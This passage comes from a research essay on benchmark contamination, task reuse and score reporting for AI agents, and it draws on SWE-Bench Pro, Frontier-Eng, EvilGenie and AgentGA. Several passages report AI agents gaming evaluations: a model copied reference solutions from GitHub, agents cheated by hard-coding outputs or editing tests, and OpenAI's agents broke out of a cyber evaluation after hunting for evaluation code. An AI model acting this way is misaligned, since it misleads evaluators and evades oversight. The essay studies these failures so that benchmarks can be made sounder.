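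If the agent sees a score after each of 100 attempts, it can gradually tailor its program to the hidden instance. The builder should therefore use one set of seeds for feedback and another for the final score. Where a generator exists, hidden seeds are a better choice than a fully private task because outsiders can still read the generator and the evaluator.

Canary strings take the least effort of these remedies. A canary string is a long, random piece of text that the builder puts in every file of a benchmark, so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. If a model can later write out the string without being shown it, the model has almost certainly trained on a marked file. The method works only if developers run the filter and people who copy a task keep the marker. It also can't catch a student's allocator or a printed truss design, which never carried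 the marker.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the text of benchmark questions with some of the internal numbers a language model computes when it reads them. A model could generate its answers from these numbers, but ordinary training needs the text. Because the numbers differ between models, the published ones would come from a reference model and have to be translated for each new model.

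This proposal has not been tested as a benchmark, and a model that can answer a question from these numbers might also be able to write the question out if asked. The proposal also suits engineering tasks poorly. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish the answers in plain text because they consider an answer useless without its question. But for a well-known truss the question is already public, so a list of 45 cross-sections would reveal the solution.

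### A cleaner replacement with other faults

Keeping a benchmark private also hides its mistakes, and SWE-Bench Pro shows how many there can be. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, after finding that models recalled far less of Pro's answers. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports on the company's audit of the replacement benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

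The audit found four main faults. Some tests required code details that the task never mentioned, some task descriptions omitted requirements that the tests enforced, some descriptions were misleading, and some tests were weak enough to accept incomplete work. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. The other three faults, which could cause a correct solution to fail, account for roughly 25%.

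This makes the 80.3% look strange, because if a quarter of the tasks reliably rejected correct work, no model should have scored above about 75% by engineering alone. Some models may have guessed the unstated requirements, and some broken tasks accept some correct solutions. But models could also have remembered the answers or looked them up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

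Their new version repairs 391 of the 731 tasks and discards 89. Many of the repairs concern only the grading software. Excluding those and some miscellaneous edits, 212 tasks (29%) had a faulty description or faulty tests. This is very close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits may not have picked the same tasks.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours repairing the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. Whenever they changed a task's description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. They kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Benchmark builders who adapt a contest problem could use the same check to find out whether the converted description still contains enough information to solve it.

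But the repairs don't address memorisation. Dan and colleagues left every reference solution unchanged, and the original fixes are still public. A model that has memorised a fix will pass, perhaps more easily than before, because the tests are now fairer. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new version, and it's impossible to tell from the score alone how much of that is recall.

Outsiders could find these faults because the tasks were public. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, all private, so nobody outside Specific Labs can easily check them. Using Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeds in 38.8% of its runs on Real-SWE and solves 99.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The private tasks may be harder, the model may remember the public ones, or some of the private tasks may be broken. If three of the ten rejected correct work, no agent could honestly score above 70%.

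Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail should include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The owner of a private benchmark can provide most of this without revealing its current tasks. The owner could let outside engineers inspect those tasks in confidence and publish their findings, and could release each batch of tasks after retiring it.

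## Reuse of borrowed tasks: repackaging, training, permission and reporting

Once a task is public, other people can reuse it, and each new use can change what a score on it means. There are four common kinds of reuse:

- repackaging, where a builder puts an existing task into a new benchmark;
- changing the objective, where a builder keeps the problem but measures something else;
- training, where a developer uses the tasks, solutions or evaluators to improve a model;
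- citing, where somebody sets old published scores beside new ones.

### From EngDesign to Frontier-Eng

One of the 47 tasks in *Frontier-Eng* bundles seven problems from an earlier benchmark, EngDesign. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how EngDesign was built. Graduate students and researchers proposed tasks based on open resources and their own expertise. An AI model checked whether each task description contained enough information, and then human reviewers, including faculty experts, examined the task.

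Some of the material is older still. The references in *Toward Engineering AGI* include slides on CPU control logic from a University of Illinois course and a public Python program for topology optimisation, which works out where in a structure to put a limited amount of material. The bundle contains a problem on each topic, so the CPU-logic problem probably comes from coursework and the topology problem from open-source code.

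The problems changed considerably on the way into Frontier-Eng:

| | EngDesign | Frontier-Eng |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 101 separate tasks in nine fields | Seven problems in one task |
| Result | A pass or fail and a score out of 100 for each task | The mean of seven sub-scores |
| Attempts | Three independent trials | 100 iterations with feedback, keeping the best score |
| Starting point | A task description | A description and a working solution |

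Averaging hides how many problems an agent passed. An agent that scores 100 on two of the seven problems and 0 on the rest gets 28.6 for the bundle, the same as an agent that scores 28.6 on all seven. Under EngDesign's rules, the first agent passes two problems and the second passes none. The bundle also has little effect on the headline ranking because it is only one of 47 tasks, and each problem is a seventh of that task.

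Feedback also makes the scores hard to compare, because an agent that gets 100 rounds of it is taking a much easier test, even if the problems are identical. The best model in EngDesign's main results, o3, passed 34.4% of the tasks without feedback. On a subset of 71 tasks, it passed almost 60% after ten rounds.

Guo and colleagues also labelled the errors in failed answers from three models. Between 10.5% and 18.8% of the labels were for relying too heavily on prior knowledge, meaning the model applied a textbook solution without adapting it to the task. These labels provide useful evidence about the difference between recall and design that a mean of seven scores does not.

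It is also harder to tell where the problems came from, because the catalogue in *Frontier-Eng* gives only five topics for the seven problems and doesn't name the original tasks. The benchmark also has a separate topology-optimisation task, so a model that remembers one good program of this kind could benefit twice.

Repackaging doesn't have to make a task worse. Frontier-Eng applies its usual independent checks to the topology design and the robot's path as well. But a builder who improves an evaluator should report the change, because it alone may make the new scores differ from the old ones.

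### Using the same problem to measure something else

EvilGenie uses contest programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark to test whether agents cheat. It gives agents easy ways to do so, such as hard-coding the expected outputs or editing the test files. The problems can stay the same, but the benchmark now measures how often agents cheat, so a high rate is a bad result. RLE-Bench makes a similar change of objective by using a simulated kitchen to test how well agents write manuals.

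Contamination can make an agent look more honest on a test of cheating, because an agent that remembers a correct solution has little reason to cheat. Suppose an agent cheats on a fifth of the problems it can't solve and never on the others. If it can solve 50 out of 100, it cheats on 10. If it also remembers solutions to another 30, it cheats on only 4, although it is just as likely to cheat when stuck.

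A builder could correct for this by running the agent in an environment without the loopholes to find out which problems it can solve. The cheating rate on the problems it fails there would be more informative than the rate on all of them, and more comparable between a model that has seen the contest's solutions and one that hasn't.

### How an archive becomes training material

Contest problems are good for both training and testing, largely because a program can check the answers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers, nearly all on AI agents that attack computer systems to find their weaknesses, and concluded that capture-the-flag platforms are now used for training as well as testing.

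Researchers can turn an archive's write-ups into worked examples and train a model to imitate them. Developers did this for a system called Cipher, using 300 write-ups of challenges from the website HackTheBox. According to He and colleagues, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model matched one with 70 billion parameters.

A developer can also train a model without write-ups, by setting up the challenges, letting the model attempt them many times and rewarding it whenever it submits the right flag. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Pentest-R1 applies it to capture-the-flag challenges. So an organiser who withholds every solution but publishes a working evaluator has still given developers something to train on. Developers can likewise train on an engineering benchmark that has a public simulator.

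A flawed evaluator produces some wrong scores when a task is used as a benchmark, but when the task is used for training, it can also teach the model to look for flaws. Angulo and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation in July 2026, the company noted that earlier training had reinforced searching the environment for hidden files and evaluation code.

Testing a model can expose tasks to its developer, who could then train on them. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through their web interfaces. Exposure doesn't prove that a developer trained on the samples.

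### Separating training problems from test problems

A developer who trains on an archive has to keep some of it for testing, and can easily split it badly. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 problems with two write-ups each, and the developer sets aside a random 10% of the 2,000 files for testing. For any write-up in the test set, there is a 90% chance that the other write-up of the same problem is in the training set. Most of the test problems therefore also appear in the training set, even though no file is in both.

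It is better to assign each problem, with everything written about it, to either training or testing. This requires a list of the names under which the problem appears. The job-shop instance ta45, for example, is in several public collections in different formats, so software that compares files could easily treat it as several problems. Repackaging can also hide duplicates. A developer who trained on the 67 tasks that EngDesign offers openly and then tested on Frontier-Eng might be testing on training problems without knowing it.

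Splitting by problem may still not be enough, because problems from one contest often share an author, a server or a piece of code. A write-up of one problem can give away part of another. Putting all of a contest's problems in the same split prevents this. Testing on contests held after all the training contests is better still, because the training write-ups can't describe problems that didn't exist yet.

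For scheduling problems, the event an instance comes from matters less than the generator that produced it. An agent trained on 70 of Taillard's 80 job-shop instances and tested on the other ten has not seen the optimal schedules for those ten, but it has practised on problems from the same generator. This split is acceptable for claims about random job shops of this type, but claims about scheduling in real factories should be tested on instances from another source.

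### Permission to use a task

Each Kaggle competition has its own rules, which people have to accept before downloading the data, so a public competition page doesn't by itself give permission to reuse the data. The rules commonly forbid sharing the data with anyone who hasn't accepted them, and some allow only non-commercial use. Someone building a benchmark from 75 competitions therefore has to read the rules for each one.

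Builders can avoid some of the difficulty by distributing instructions instead of data. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), who tested an agent on Kaggle competitions in *AGENTGA*, plan to release configuration files and checksums (short codes for confirming that files match). Users must supply the competition data themselves.

Course material has different restrictions because teachers want to keep solutions private. A benchmark builder could respect the terms of a lab handout and still reveal solutions by publishing an agent's full logs. For example, if the assignment is to write a memory allocator, the log of a successful run contains a working one that students could copy.

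Rights holders sometimes object to reuse. In January 2025, Hugging Face disabled access to a copy of MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics competitions, after a copyright complaint from Art of Problem Solving, which publishes such problems with solutions. People could no longer download the benchmark from that page, but the takedown couldn't remove the problems from models already trained on them.

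Licences can also affect what a benchmark measures. Of EngDesign's 101 tasks, 34 need specialised software such as MATLAB or Cadence to evaluate, so Guo and colleagues left them out of the open version. Those 34 include all five analogue circuit design tasks, and no model passed any of those five. The open version therefore lacks the benchmark's hardest field.

Benchmark builders need to check both whether they have permission to use a task and whether it is a good test, and a licence file covers only permission. Anyone may be free to use a famous scheduling problem whose optimal solution is in print, but an agent could get a perfect score on it from memory. An unpublished exam could be an excellent test that the university doesn't want anybody to use.

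### Comparing two agents built on the same model

People who use public tasks despite the contamination risk sometimes compare only agents that share a model. The model's training data is then the same for both agents, but any advantage from memory may not cancel out.

AgentGA, a harness by Tan and colleagues, is a good case for testing this assumption. It launches a series of fresh agents on a machine-learning task and lets later agents read the files of successful earlier ones. On 16 public Kaggle competitions, its solutions beat an average of 71.1% of the teams on the leaderboard, compared with 57.6% for AIDE, an older harness, using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. AgentGA ranked higher than AIDE in 14 of the 16.

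They say the shared model gives both agents a common source of possible exposure, but they don't claim that this makes the comparison fair. They acknowledge that the agents may exploit any exposure differently and that nobody has measured the effect.

This caution is justified, because a harness that makes more attempts gives the model more chances to remember something. If the model has a probability *p* of recalling a winning trick on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of recalling the trick at least once in *n* attempts is

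$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* were 2%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of recalling a trick at least once would be 33% in 20 attempts and 97% in 180. AIDE had 20 steps, while AgentGA had a nominal limit of 180 new scored experiments and used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as AIDE. Real attempts aren't independent, but the difference could still be large. AgentGA also passes good solutions on to later agents, so it can preserve a trick that the model recalled only once.

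In one of the paper's control experiments, every agent started from scratch and couldn't read earlier work. With the full budget, this version still beat 67.3% of teams, keeping about 70% of AgentGA's lead over AIDE. Most of the lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on passing solutions from one agent to another. Many fresh starts would help an agent whether it recalls solutions or searches for them, so the experiment can't distinguish the two.

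AgentGA's weakest results are evidence that it wasn't recalling leading entries in every competition. Its final solution beat only 26% of teams in a competition from July 2021 and 39% in one from February 2022. An agent that could reproduce a leading entry from memory should have done far better. This doesn't rule out recall in the other competitions, where some of AgentGA's results were excellent.

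Running both harnesses on competitions that began after the model's training cutoff would test whether differences in recall explain AgentGA's lead. If AgentGA led by 13.5 points on the old competitions and by about the same on the new ones, differences in recall would probably be unimportant. If the lead fell to 5 points, recall could explain up to 8.5 points of the lead on the old competitions. The test would need quite a few new competitions, because the lead varies a lot from one to the next.

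Tan and colleagues also include AIDE's published result with GPT-4 Turbo, which beat 51.4% of teams, beside their own runs. AIDE's 6-point improvement with DeepSeek could come from a better model, changes to the harness or greater exposure to the competitions. They rightly label the older result as a reference, not a controlled comparison.

Their comparison with human teams is cleaner than MLE-bench's in one respect. The agent and the teams faced the same test data, because Kaggle scored the final predictions on its official leaderboard.

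### How much evaluators report now

A reader can judge a reused task only if somebody has recorded what happened to it. The audit by Angulo and colleagues suggests that this is rare. They calculated how often 38 documents fully reported several basic facts about a score:

| What the document reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Separate scores for named groups of tasks | 39% |
| The harness and the effort allowed | 13% |
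| Whether others can generate new versions of the test | 11% |
| A control against direct contamination | 5% |
| A control against derivative contamination | 0% |

No document covered all five types of contamination. Benchmark papers did best, with 63% giving separate scores for groups of tasks, while none of the 12 system cards did. The comparison is a little unfair to system cards, because each covers dozens of evaluations and the coders examined only the first capability score in each document. The 39% could also be anywhere from 14% to 51%, depending on how one settles the coders' disagreements.

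Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields to accompany each published score. The first gives results for subgroups. The second describes the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the tester chose the final result. In the third, the tester marks each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. In the fourth, the tester states whether a public procedure exists for generating new tasks.

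Allowing "unknown" is sensible, because a tester who can't find out would otherwise have to guess or leave a blank. The tester should also say whether nobody outside could know, nobody checked, or somebody knows but won't say. These call for different responses, since an outsider can often fix the second problem in an afternoon but can't fix the first.

The form is harder to fill in correctly than it looks. In a worked example about clinical genetics, the tester marks contamination during the run as "controlled" because the network was off and somebody reviewed the transcripts. But nobody monitored whether the agent had broken out of its environment, so under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown". The accompanying software flags the tester's entry.

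The form also relies on honest reporting. It doesn't cover faults in the evaluator, permission, or changes to a borrowed task, so a record of reuse needs a few more lines for these.

### A record for the 2015 truss

Here is such a record for Claude Opus 4.6's score of −968.5, the best of the nine models' scores on Frontier-Eng's version of the 2015 ISCSO truss. It uses only public information, so Einsia AI could probably fill in several of the unknowns.

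| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | The 2015 student contest, repackaged in Frontier-Eng |
| Changes to the loads or limits | Unknown: the task description doesn't list them |
| Changes to the search budget | The contest allowed 7,000 structural analyses; Frontier-Eng states no such limit |
| Permission | The problem is public; licence unknown |
| Use in training | Unknown: only the developer could say |
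| Results for subgroups | Not applicable, because there is only one truss |
| Harness and effort | OpenEvolve, 100 iterations, best feasible score; version unknown |
| Direct contamination | Unknown: no published search of the training data |
| Derivative contamination | Not controlled: a 2025 paper prints a complete design |
| Temporal contamination | Not controlled: the contest ended years before the model's training |
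| Distributional contamination | Not controlled: no published score on an altered truss |
| Answers found during the run | Unknown: candidates ran in isolated folders, but network access isn't stated |
| Generating new versions | Fixed task, with no published generator |
| Evaluator | Newly written; agreement with the contest's rules unknown |

The entry for direct contamination could be a little more reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6 must have finished training before Einsia AI tested it, so it is unlikely to have seen Frontier-Eng's own files unless they were online before training ended.

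The last line matters most for this score, since no truss that light could carry the contest's loads. It is also one of the easiest to fill in. Someone could run the design that Paknahad and colleagues printed through both Frontier-Eng's evaluator and an ordinary structural-analysis program set to the contest's loads. If the two programs gave different weights, the units or dimensions would have changed. If they gave different stresses, the loads would probably be different. If everything matched, including the limits, no real truss could have earned the score, and the next step would be to find out why the evaluator accepted the design that received it.
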